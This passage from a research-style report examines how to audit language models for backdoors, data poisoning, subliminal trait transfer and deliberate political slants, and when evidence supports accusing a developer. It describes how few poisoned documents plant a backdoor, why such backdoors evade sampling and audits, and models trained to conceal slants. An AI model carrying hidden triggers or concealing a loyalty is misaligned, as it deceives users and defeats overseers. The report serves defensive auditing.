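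| Kalavasis and colleagues | Weights | Networks obfuscated after training | One-way functions and secure obfuscation exist | The model before obfuscation |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | None for hiding the backdoor; standard cryptographic ones to stop others from using it | Random numbers in the first layer |

When a backdoor is added to an existing model, it is less clear what the result should resemble to count as undetectable, because there is no natural set of clean versions. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) creates such a set by adding small random changes to the weights of a benign model. Whether a backdoor counts as undetectable then depends on which clean models the researchers choose for comparison.

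### Do the theorems apply to poisoned data?

None of these backdoors comes from manipulated training data. In the white-box theorems of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, the trainer uses exactly the data the client supplied. They thought a backdoor planted by poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because statistical methods for finding poisoned examples already existed.

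*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit on poisoning. An attacker who only supplies labelled examples cannot teach a model a rule for recognising triggers that is too hard for an auditor to learn by the same training on as many labelled examples. The model learns the rule through training, so an auditor with that many examples could run the same training and obtain a program that recognises triggers as accurately as the backdoored model does.

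Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was in the upper half of its range. After training on 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models applied the rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the auditor's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Neither the backdoored models nor the auditor's models did better than guessing on new lists, although the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples.

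The proof rules out one way of hiding a backdoor, but it doesn't make a clean audit more reassuring. It assumes the auditor already has labelled examples of triggers, which an auditor who has found nothing lacks. Kaneko notes that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or optimise the training texts themselves.

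*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) examines a defender who has to recognise the trigger when somebody uses it. This is impossible for classes of functions complex enough to support obfuscation, but for simpler classes it can be easier than learning the function. The paper's attacker chooses the backdoored function directly, which an attacker who only poisons data cannot do.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for certain tasks, a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it. Their method depends on mathematical regularities in the correct answers, and answers to questions about a politician presumably lack them.

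The theorems show that certain backdoors escape every efficient test, but they don't show this for ordinary poisoning. As Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude, no detector can catch every backdoor, so researchers can only compare detectors on a given class of backdoors.

### How few documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models to find out how many poisoned documents are needed to plant a simple backdoor, which makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They found that 250 documents, containing about 420,000 tokens, were enough at every model size. This was 0.0035% of the training text for the model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for the one with 13 billion.

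Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When the team increased the clean examples for Llama 3.1 8B from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The team did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, but further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor that makes a software agent write a harmful command survives in the finished agent. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and the more effective of two triggers, the smallest agent wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts, and the largest did so on 92.7%. With the other trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005% of the text), the largest agent did so on 1.4% of prompts, though this figure is rough because it comes from a single training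 run.

An auditor could miss a backdoor this weak even after guessing the trigger. If the auditor put the trigger into 50 different prompts and ran each 32 times, for a total of 1,600 answers, the probability of never seeing the command would be 0.986⁵⁰, or about 49%.

Poisoning can have a less lasting effect on larger models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), the poison was text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and made up 0.001% to 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. This text made the models assign a higher probability to sentences favouring that company. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of this shift, but a model about ten times as large kept less than 15%.

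The number of poisoned examples does not always matter more than their share. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning data to plant a hidden liking for a person, country or religion, and the strength of that liking depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one simple backdoor and is not a general threshold for poisoning.

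### Why a tiny share leaves little trace

Estimates of a model's overall data mix cannot detect 250 poisoned documents. Even the tokenizer method's typical error for English text is about 8,000 times the poisoned share of the largest model's data.

Even reading a sample of the training data would probably not help. If documents average 1,000 tokens, that model's training text contains about 260 million of them. An auditor who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 3 million.

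The poison also has little effect on the model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched clean and poisoned models and compared their perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so a higher value means worse predictions. The relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ,

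where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. Suppose that 1% poison raises perplexity by 1%. If a is 1, then 0.00016% poison raises it by 0.00016%. If a is only 0.5, the increase is still just 0.013%. An auditor without a clean twin of the model could hardly notice either change. Halder and colleagues used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do, so applying their law to such tiny amounts is an extrapolation.

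The backdoor can still work because its effect is concentrated on a few inputs. If the trigger is rare, almost all the training text that contains it is in the poisoned documents, so they probably provide most of the evidence about what should follow it. They hardly affect the model's predictions for ordinary text.

### Training data can look innocent

An auditor who obtains all the training data may still see nothing wrong with it. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original experiment. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love cats, then had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything else and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest.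 When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the cat.

Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B. The student usually has to come from the same original model as the teacher. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile in open models, where it depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

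The effect also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in its fine-tuning, but in 12.9% without a system prompt. The rate before fine-tuning was 8.9%. An auditor who tested the model without the system prompt would have missed most of the effect.

Reading the data more carefully may not help, because the hidden signal doesn't seem to be in the meaning of the numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) traces it to meaningless quirks in the teacher's weights and activations. The student may be easier to examine than the data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a single direction in the activations carries the trait in both teacher and student, and model diffing can find this kind of change.

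An auditor who has the data can also use a model to interpret it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the system prompt s that makes the teacher's answers most probable, by minimising

loss(s) = average of −ln P(answer | request, s).

With enough data, the teacher's prompt has the lowest loss. One program searches for this prompt by first optimising a prompt made of numbers instead of words, then asking the model to put it into words and keeping the sentences that reduce the loss most. The result named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Of eight other methods, one named it in 7 runs and the rest never did. The search used the same model that had generated the data, and an auditor may not know which model that was.

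These experiments mostly involve harmless preferences, but Draganov and colleagues transferred hidden sentiments between different model families. None of the data filters they tested reliably stopped the transfer, though audits of the finished models sometimes detected it. A developer who trains a new model on an older one's answers may also accidentally pass on a trait that nobody knew about.

### How far should a clean result lower suspicion?

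Suppose that an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody manipulated a model. The auditor's test catches 60% of planted cases of the same kind and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be manipulated, and the test would catch 60 and miss 40. All 900 clean models would pass. A model that passes is therefore one of 940, of which 40 are manipulated, so the remaining suspicion is

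40 / 940 ≈ 4.3%.

In general, if p is the suspicion before the test, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the suspicion after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

A false-positive rate of 5% would change the answer only from 4.3% to 4.5%. False alarms matter a great deal when a test flags a model, but much less when it doesn't. The detection rate matters far more here, as these figures without false alarms show:

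| Detection rate | Suspicion after a clean result, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 47.4% |
| 60% | 4.3% | 28.6% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The detection rate is an estimate. If the 60% comes from catching 12 of 20 planted cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%, and the probability of manipulation after a clean audit could be from 2% to 7%. Catching 120 of 200 would narrow that range to between 3.6% and 5%.

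The planted cases must also resemble the suspected manipulation. Suppose the original 10% suspicion is split evenly between a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase and a slant about one politician. If the test catches 60% of such backdoors but none of the slants, a clean result lowers the total suspicion only to 7.2%. Likewise, a clean result from Lamerton and Roger's prompts that don't name the politician would be almost no evidence against a similar loyalty.

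A second test helps most if it has different weaknesses from the first. If two tests each catch 60% of cases and their errors are independent, together they miss 16%, so finding nothing with both would lower a 10% suspicion of manipulation to 1.7%. If they always missed the same cases, the second test would add nothing. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that some ways of hiding a backdoor defeated comparisons of outputs and activations but not of weights, while others defeated only comparisons of weights. An auditor with both models should therefore use both kinds of comparison.

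### Reporting a negative result

"No evidence of manipulation" is not a useful finding unless readers know what the auditors looked for and how often they would have found it. With invented numbers, a better report might read:

The auditors ran a fixed copy of the model without web search, with and without its default system prompt. They asked matched questions about 50 politicians in English, Chinese and Russian, and tried 24,000 single tokens as triggers for harmful answers. They found no manipulation. In blind trials on altered copies of the same model, these tests caught 24 of 40 one-token backdoors and 3 of 20 slants that appeared only for certain users, and flagged none of 60 clean copies. The auditors did not test longer triggers, other languages or the use of software tools.

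The relevant detection rate is 60% for one-token backdoors but 15% for a slant aimed at officials. At 15%, an audit that finds nothing lowers a 10% suspicion of such a slant only to 8.6%. The list of untested cases also matters, because even a token search that uses as much compute as ToxScreen's doesn't cover phrases.

An audit report should give the number of answers behind each claim. If none of 300 independent answers showed a slant, the rule of three puts the slant's frequency below about 1%, but only for prompts like the ones tested. This result sets no useful limit on a behaviour that needs a trigger the auditors never used.

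Auditors who have the weights can estimate how often their tests catch manipulation by fine-tuning known changes into some copies of the suspect model. Colleagues who don't know which copies were altered then run the same tests. The auditors should set the thresholds beforehand, because adjusting them to catch the planted cases would inflate the detection rate. Even then, the rate may overstate how often the tests would catch behaviours that entered during pretraining, since narrow fine-tuning often leaves clearer traces. The detection rate for one-sided omissions from the pretraining data is unknown, because no blind trial has yet included them.

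## What evidence would justify an accusation of intent?

An auditor whose test flags a model cannot yet accuse anyone, because most flagged models may be clean. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 is manipulated, and that the test catches 90% of manipulated models and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 90 of the 100 manipulated ones and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. The probability that a flagged model is manipulated is therefore

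90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%.

In this case, a flagged model has a 92% chance of being clean, even though the false-positive rate is only 1%. Lawyers call the mistake of equating these two probabilities the prosecutor's fallacy.

### Why two tests on one model are rarely independent

If the auditor runs a second, equally good test on the flagged models, and its errors have nothing to do with those of the first, it will flag 81 of the 90 manipulated models and about 10 of the 999 clean ones. A model that fails both tests is manipulated with probability 81/91, or about 89%. The same calculation is shorter in odds, since each test multiplies them by its likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.01, or 90:

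1/999 × 90 × 90 ≈ 8.1, or about 8 to 1.

But both tests examine the same model, so the same property may cause a false alarm in both. A clean model with poor safety training may comply with harmful requests after almost any random token, and may also comply when an auditor prefills its answer. In the experiments by Petrowitsch and colleagues, a clean control ranked refusal words near the top because its fine-tuning data contained harmful requests, and any other test sensitive to such data could raise the same false alarm. If the second test wrongly flagged half of the 999 clean models, the probability of manipulation after two flags would be 81/581, or about 14%.

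Auditors can check for this by running both tests on the same clean models and counting how often both wrongly flag the same model. By the rule of three, confirming a joint false-positive rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean models, so in practice nobody will know the rate that precisely.

Nobody knows the base rate either. An auditor might reasonably start with a higher probability for a developer with a known motive. If that probability is 1 in 10, a single flag raises it to about 91%. But the auditor must not count the same evidence twice. If the model's odd answers are what raised the initial suspicion to 1 in 10, a test that detects those same answers adds almost no new evidence.

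### Accidents that look like manipulation

These calculations also assume that unmanipulated models resemble the clean models researchers train for comparison. Some real models will have picked up a slant by accident, and a test for the slant will flag those too. Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 models have an accidental slant that looks exactly like a deliberate one. The test would flag 90 manipulated models, 4,500 accidentally slanted ones and 949 of the remaining 94,900, so 1.6% of the flagged models would be manipulated.

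A second independent test would remove nearly all the ordinary models but raise the probability of manipulation only to 2.0%. More tests of this kind would not raise it further, because only 100 of the 5,100 slanted models were manipulated. To reach 50%, the auditor would need a finding 50 times more likely if the slant was deliberate than if it was accidental.

Such a finding has to count against a particular rival explanation. These are the main ones:

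| Rival explanation | Finding that would count against it | Why some doubt would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted web text | Models trained on similar web text, or from the same base model, lack the slant | The suspect's developer may have collected different websites |
| Careless filtering | The slant separates subjects that a general filter would treat alike, such as the same protest in two countries | A list of blocked words can have odd gaps |
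| Data generated by another model | The other model lacks the slant, or the suspect had it before training on that data | The developer may have used several models and named only one |
| Poisoning by a third party | The slant appears in training data that only the developer's staff could have written | An employee may have acted alone |
| Service settings | The slant remains in downloaded weights, run without a system prompt, filter or web search | The hosted service may use a different version |

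The comparison with Llama 3.3 ruled out pretraining text as the cause of refusals in the DeepSeek model that Rager and colleagues studied, but the model might have copied them from a larger one. An auditor could test this by asking the larger model the same questions. If it also refused, the auditor would have to ask whether its developers intended the refusals.

Third-party poisoning is particularly hard to exclude from outside because a poisoner can choose any behaviour, including one that benefits the developer. Investigators can test for it by reporting the slant and checking the next version. A developer who learns of poisoned data would normally try to remove it, so a slant that persists through several retrained versions looks less like an unwanted attack. However, it may also persist because the poisoned pages are still on the web and the developer's filters keep missing them.

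Ruling out these five explanations would not prove intent, since accidental causes can combine and the list may be incomplete. Pan and Xu similarly say that each alternative they considered may still explain some of the refusals.

### Signs of design

An auditor also needs positive evidence, such as a narrow distinction in a model's behavior that matches somebody's interest. For example, Liu and colleagues found a difference in how models treat protests in Chinese and foreign cities, which is exactly the difference the Chinese government would want. Such a distinction is much better evidence than a general slant, because distinctions this sharp are rare in ordinary web text. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* similarly argues that defenders have something to look for because a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary.

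The match is weaker evidence if the auditor chose the beneficiary after seeing the results, since almost any slant benefits somebody. The beneficiary may also not be responsible. Text that favours Boeing over Airbus could come from Boeing, an investor or an enthusiastic airline employee, and the developer might know nothing about it. The same paper mentions a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. An owner could have instructed it to do this, but a model that has learned who made it might also treat a question about its opinions as a question about its maker's.

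A change that coincides with a new law or an event is another sign, as in Pan and Xu's comparison of models from before and after China's 2023 rules. This evidence is stronger the more other dates the change could have fallen on. Suppose a developer released ten versions of a model and the refusals began abruptly in the first version after a new law. If an accidental change was equally likely in any version, it had a 1 in 10 chance of appearing in that one, so the likelihood ratio is at most 10. If the auditor would have given equal weight to a match with either of two other events, the ratio is at most about 3. New versions also differ from old ones in many ways at once, so the auditor should check whether refusals on unrelated subjects changed at the same time.

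Training a model to conceal its slant would be a more incriminating sign, because a developer has little reason to do this for a slant that nobody intended. Such training is hard to recognise from a model's answers, because a model with no secret loyalty and a model that has learned to conceal one will both deny having it. A model that absorbed a slant from its training text will probably deny it too, because nothing in its training taught it to describe its own biases. When Pan and Xu asked a Chinese model about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, it replied that no official information in China identified him as a democracy activist, and added that everyone should obey the law. This sounds like a trained evasion, but the model may have learned the wording from official statements. Training examples that teach the model to deny a specific behaviour would be strong evidence of concealment,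 but an outsider will seldom see them.

Concealment may also be clearly deliberate without involving training data. When asked some questions, Baidu's Ernie Bot suggested changing the topic, and the service then erased the earlier conversation from the user's history. Somebody must have written code to do this, which shows that the company restricts the subject but not that it removed the subject from the training data.

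Documents and admissions from outside the model are usually the strongest evidence of intent, because they can record what someone decided and why. Pan and Xu describe several from China, including the 2023 rules and audits in which the regulator checked how models handle sensitive questions. In 2024, 238 AI services completed the required filing with the regulator. These facts establish a motive and some pressure to comply, but they don't show what any one company did to its data.

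The regulator's report that the company BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" comes closer to showing intent, but it describes a campaign that began in April 2025. Pan and Xu tested a BaiChuan model from 2023, so the change cannot explain the refusals they found. The report gives the purpose as "data compliance and legality", which might mean copyright or privacy as well as politics. The regulator also had an interest in making its campaign look successful.

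Companies also have an interest in how an incident is explained. When xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change for Grok's answers about South Africa, it admitted that somebody had acted on purpose but denied that the company had. Dated records of who changed what are more convincing than a statement a company issues after a scandal.

### How sure is sure enough?

The evidence an auditor needs depends on what will happen next. If a wrong accusation costs A and a missed case of manipulation costs M, acting is worthwhile when the probability of manipulation exceeds

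A / (A + M).

Suppose a ministry is choosing between two chatbots of similar quality. Wrongly rejecting one would do little harm, while buying a manipulated one might do 20 times as much. Rejection is then justified when the probability of manipulation exceeds 1/21, or about 5%, so the 8% from a single flag would be enough to choose the other chatbot. The ministry doesn't need to establish intent, because an accidental slant could harm its users just as much. But it should not announce that it rejected the chatbot for being manipulated.

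Opening an inquiry requires even less evidence. A documented, repeatable difference in the model's answers to matched questions is enough to ask the developer for an explanation, provided that the inquiry stays private or describes only the difference.

If publishing a false accusation is 20 times as harmful as staying silent about a true one, the threshold for publishing is a 20/21, or about 95%, probability that the accusation is true. A journalist can meet that threshold much more easily for a claim about a model's odd behavior than for a claim that the company planned it. A sound count is enough to show that a model refuses far more requests about China than about other countries. To claim that the company trained it to protect the Chinese government, the journalist also needs evidence against the rival explanations, preferably including a document that shows the intent.

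A US civil claimant usually has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true, but many states require "clear and convincing" evidence of fraud, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. No test of a model's outputs or weights could meet the criminal standard for intent on its own, because even a perfect demonstration of a backdoor doesn't show who planted it.

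### Reporting a likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists face a similar problem with fingerprints and DNA. Many European laboratories ask examiners to report a likelihood ratio instead of a verdict, and leave the court to combine it with the other evidence. On common verbal scales, a ratio between 10 and 100 counts as moderate support. The test at the start of this calculation has a ratio of 90, so it would fall in that range. "Moderate" is a fair label because such a result can still leave a 92% chance of innocence.

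A likelihood ratio compares two specific explanations. An auditor might find that a pattern of refusals is 90 times more probable if the developer trained the model to refuse than if the model learned to refuse from web text. The ratio for the same pattern could be close to 1 if the alternative is that the model copied the refusals from another model. A report that gives only the first figure would mislead its readers.

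The false-positive rate also depends on the comparison group. Rezaei and Liu point out that DNA analysts calculate the chance of a random match within the relevant population, because genetic variants are more common in some ethnic groups than in others. An auditor who finds pro-government answers in a Chinese chatbot should compare it with models trained on a similar amount of Chinese text, because a false-positive rate measured on English-language models could be far too low.

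Rezaei and Liu conclude that membership inference should not be used alone as a gold standard for prosecution, the way DNA matching is. They think it can help an investigation when a positive result can lead to further evidence, or when other evidence has already ruled out all the similar documents. The same standard seems reasonable for most methods that search for triggers or inspect a model's weights.

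### Would a US court admit the evidence?

Before a US jury can weigh an audit, the judge has to decide whether to admit it as evidence. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions that federal judges may ask about an expert's method: whether it can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether the relevant field generally accepts it. Judges treat these questions as a flexible guide.

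Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires the side presenting an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case.

A canary test would probably do well by these standards, because anyone can repeat the ranking, and the error rate is known because the canary was chosen at random. A list of words that became more likely after fine-tuning would do worse, because several of the methods that produce such lists have no published false-positive rate on real models, and there is no agreed way to interpret the lists. Opposing counsel could challenge evidence from probes by citing Frank's demonstration that probes can separate shuffled labels perfectly.

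Many audits use AI to judge the evidence. A language model may score thousands of answers, or an automated auditor may flag conversations that look suspicious. Rule 702 applies if an expert relies on those results in testimony. It is less clear which rule applies if someone submits them without an expert. A proposed Rule 707 would settle this by imposing Rule 702's four requirements.

The rule has not taken effect and may never do so. The committee that drafts evidence rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice opposed, and the public could comment until 16 February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union,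 replied that courts were already seeing AI evidence presented without experts, especially in criminal cases.

In its report of 17 May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) declined to advance the proposal. It revised the text, which would need a new round of public comment, and planned to consult technical experts in the autumn. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version was at the time more than three years from taking effect. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

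The draft is still useful to auditors because its explanatory note lists what a judge should look for. The AI process should have passed validation in circumstances similar to the case. Someone independent of its developer should have evaluated it, and the other side should have access to it. The judge should also ask what records the process keeps and whether anyone can reproduce its output. If nobody can explain how the process reached a result, the judge should usually exclude that result, unless validation studies show a low error rate.

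An automated auditor tested only on fine-tuned copies of one Llama model might have trouble meeting the first of these requirements in a case about a commercial model's pretraining. Under the note, validation tests and studies showing a low error rate could also replace an expert in exceptional cases, but no automated auditor has had enough clean trials to qualify.

### What courts have inferred from outputs

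Copyright cases offer the closest precedents, because claimants have used a model's answers as evidence about its training. In the clearest one, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely ruled for GEMA. The judges compared ChatGPT's answers with the lyrics and found that the models had memorised the lyrics. According to PwC's *LG München*, a summary of the ruling, the judges ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex.

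This is the reasoning behind extraction tests, but the court did not need it to show that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, which was undisputed (Klos 2025, *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT*). The parties disputed whether the finished models still contained the lyrics. The court held that memorisation is itself a form of copying (Meese 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*).

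According to the judgment, published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), a Bavarian government database, OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the answers by trying its prompts several times and by setting up customised chatbots as experts on song lyrics. OpenAI also argued that the answers were inconsistent and that nearly all of them were inventions, not word-for-word copies. Any auditor should expect the same objections. The best protection is to record every attempt, including the failures, and to try the same prompts on songs that the model cannot have seen. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before a higher court.

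American judges have so far used outputs mainly to decide whether a lawsuit can continue. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let parts of the newspapers' case against OpenAI and Microsoft proceed. He held that the newspapers' many examples, together with publicised cases, supported a "plausible inference" that users were infringing copyright (IPWatchdog, *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive*, 2025). In October 2025, he refused to dismiss claims by a group of authors after examining two ChatGPT answers about George R. R. Martin's novels (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights*, 2025). Both rulings concerned whether the answers themselves might infringe copyright. A plausible inference is a low standard, close to what would justify opening an inquiry.

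None of these courts had to decide whether a developer chose its data to slant a model. Copyright claims concern particular works. For example, a July 2026 order by the Munich court (LG München I, 2026) bars the developer of an AI music generator from copying five named pieces of music and the chorus of a sixth for training without consent. A claim about political slant would also have to connect the data to the behaviour and the behaviour to someone's purpose, and these rulings give no example of either step.

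### A protocol for an accusation

An auditor who may have to defend a finding should plan for this before asking the model anything. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. **Register the hypotheses.** Deposit a dated document that names the suspected behaviour, the beneficiary, the questions and the result that would count as a finding. State what would count against the suspicion as well.
2. **Build matched controls.** Prepare the same questions about comparable people and countries, and choose comparison models with similar training. Include at least one model that is likely to have an accidental slant.
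3. **Measure the error rates.** Run the full procedure on models with planted slants and on clean ones, with auditors who don't know which is which. Report the number of each.
4. **Fix the conditions.** Record the model version, date, settings, system prompt and whether search was on. Keep a copy of downloadable weights.
5. **Correct for the number of tests.** Count every comparison, including those that found nothing.
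6. **Have another team repeat the work.** Give it the questions but not the results, and ask it to write some new questions of its own.
7. **Test the rival explanations.** Go through them one at a time and report those that the evidence cannot exclude.
8. **Ask the developer to reply.** Send the data and the method before publication, with specific questions, and publish the answer.

The correction in step 5 can change the result. An auditor who asks about 50 politicians in three languages makes 150 comparisons. At the usual significance level of 0.05, about 7 or 8 will look significant by chance in a model with no slant. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each comparison would need a p-value below 0.05/150, or about 0.0003. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict and is a sensible way to choose which politicians to examine further.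 The auditor can then test the suspicion with a new set of questions about only those politicians.

Results from hosted models are difficult to replicate. Michaelov and colleagues found that GPT-4o was available in three dated versions when they wrote, and that the default could change with each release. They know of no provider that guarantees lasting access to an exact version. Even a fixed version may give different answers on different hardware or numerical precision. If a second team fails to reproduce a result a month later, the original may have been wrong or the service may have changed, so both teams should run at least some of the questions at the same time.

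The developer should have a real chance to rebut the accusation. In Rezaei and Liu's hypothetical trial, the developer can test the auditor's method on new examples, such as documents created in the courtroom. An auditor could offer the same opportunity by running the test on models that the developer can prove are clean. A developer with good records might also settle the matter by producing the filter that caused the slant, along with the date and stated reason for adding it.

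A developer's refusal to answer questions about its training data is weak evidence of guilt. Most developers keep their training data secret for commercial and legal reasons, so an innocent company may well refuse too.

### Should auditors demand the data instead?

Outside testing tries to infer what the developer could look up, so critics can argue that regulators should require access to the training data instead of relying on guesswork. They can cite the American newspaper case, in which OpenAI's lawyers counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers' lawyers counted 10.8 million articles taken, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). In the authors' case, OpenAI puts the share of chat logs that reproduced text from their books at no more than 0.00007%, as MLex's *OpenAI moves for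 judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026) reports.

Each side chose the figure that helped it, and the two figures measure different things. But if 24 in 20 million is right, about one conversation in 830,000 contains a reproduction. An auditor who read 10,000 ordinary conversations would have about a 1% chance of seeing one, even if the developer had used millions of the publishers' articles. Similarly, in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, uninformed questions to the finished models revealed nothing, although an AI monitor found poisoned examples in a sample of the training data.

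Access to the weights does not fully make up for this. Michaelov and colleagues think a closed model is enough to prove that a certain output is possible, and open weights are enough to measure and compare behaviour. They think research on the mechanisms inside a model may require the training data or code as well as open weights.

Even with access to the training data, a regulator could miss manipulation, because a reasonable sample might not include the poisoned documents and a hidden preference may not be visible in the text. The developer could also hand over a cleaned copy of the data, so the regulator would need to check that the model was trained on it, for example by using dated cryptographic fingerprints of the files or rerunning a small part of the training. Copyright and privacy law may restrict who can see the files.

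The data alone may not reveal a motive either. The most useful records for judging intent are probably much smaller than the dataset: the list of excluded sources, the filter's code and change history, the instructions to the people who wrote sample answers, and the names of any models that generated training data. If a filter removed one side of a dispute, its history might show whether an engineer added a political term by request or copied an old list of spam words. A law requiring developers to preserve these records and show them to an authorised auditor with reasonable grounds would avoid many of the objections to publishing the data.

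Outside tests would still be necessary under such a law, because somebody has to provide the reasonable grounds. They also don't need the developer's cooperation. Waight and colleagues, and Pan and Xu, could study companies on two continents without asking them, and no American or European regulator can easily compel a Chinese developer to open its files. Outside tests cover the service people use, including prompts and filters that a review of the training data would miss. They can also check a developer's account, since a company that claims to have fixed a filter should be able to show that the answers changed.

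The newspapers' lawsuit has followed this route from outputs to records. Their examples of ChatGPT's answers helped keep the case from being dismissed in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over portions of its president's journal and 88 million output logs from before the company began filtering out copied text.
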